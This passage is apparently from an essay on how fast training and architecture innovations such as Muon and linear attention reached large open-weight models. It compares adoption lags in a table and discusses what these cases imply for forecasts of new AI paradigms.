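Muon is at the other extreme. It is only an optimizer, so the finished model has the same layers and runs on the same serving software. A developer can also use it for only part of a model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models built by a small team, reports a first trial of Muon on about 25 billion tokens. Training was steadier than with AdamW alone, so the team adopted Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights and kept AdamW for the rest.

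Even Muon needed changes before it worked in large models. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot added weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then tested the modified version on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

There were still serious doubts about using Muon on larger models. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025), a paper proposing a related optimizer, estimated that the existing version of Muon would add about 24 seconds of computation per step to a run like that of Llama 3 405B, or about 278 days over the run's roughly one million steps. Yet three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. Better software, such as Nvidia's and the system in *DMuon* (2026), has since removed most of the extra time.

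Developers also adopted the Muon optimizer before they fully understood it, because they could use a test run to see whether it helped. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon usually makes fast progress early in training but slows down later, and that developers still lack guidance on when to prefer AdamW.

### How much these cases can settle

Muon reached a leading open-weight model within nine months of its first publication, while Mamba took up to 30 months to reach Nemotron 3 Ultra. This fits the view that deeper changes take longer. But the result depends on where the clock starts, as it did for human feedback:

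| Starting point | Large open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 months |
| Mamba, December 2023 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | at most 30 months |
| Linear attention, 2020 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | at most about 6 years |

If we count from when linear attention became good enough to beat full attention, it spread as fast as Muon, even though it is a much deeper change. This supports a limited version of Alexander's argument, in which companies adopt an idea quickly once someone has shown that it works. But Moonshot developed Kimi Linear itself and could plan for K3 before publishing, so the true lag was probably longer than nine months.

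The longer lags are evidence against Alexander's expectation that companies could solve the problem in a few months by trying out existing proposals. Linear attention had been available since 2020, but before it was ready, researchers had to find better ways to update the memory, learn how many attention layers to keep, and write fast code. Companies had less reason to hurry while most texts were short, so the same work might have gone faster if progress had depended on it.

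Hybrid models are also a weak test of how quickly a truly new kind of AI would be adopted. They still learn by predicting text, run on ordinary GPUs, and use the same mixture-of-experts layers and post-training as other models. *Stuck on "A"* describes converting a finished transformer by replacing 21 of its 28 attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. None of these cases required new hardware or a new source of data, which is where delays would be longest on the slower view.

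There are too few cases to be confident in any general rule. Suppose Muon, Kimi Delta Attention and reasoning training count as three independent ideas that all spread within a year. Even if only 37% of useful ideas spread that fast, three picked at random would all do so about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These three are also not a fair sample, because all are known successes and Moonshot was the first to use two of them at large scale.

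The cases are even less informative about Byrnes's forecast. Linear attention was obscure for a long time and then grew rapidly, as he expects of a new paradigm. But K3 needed enormous computing power, and Moonshot acknowledged at launch that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Byrnes expects a paradigm that needs little computing power and soon surpasses everything else, and no technique adopted since 2017 has done that. He doesn't consider the history of language models "terribly strong evidence either way".
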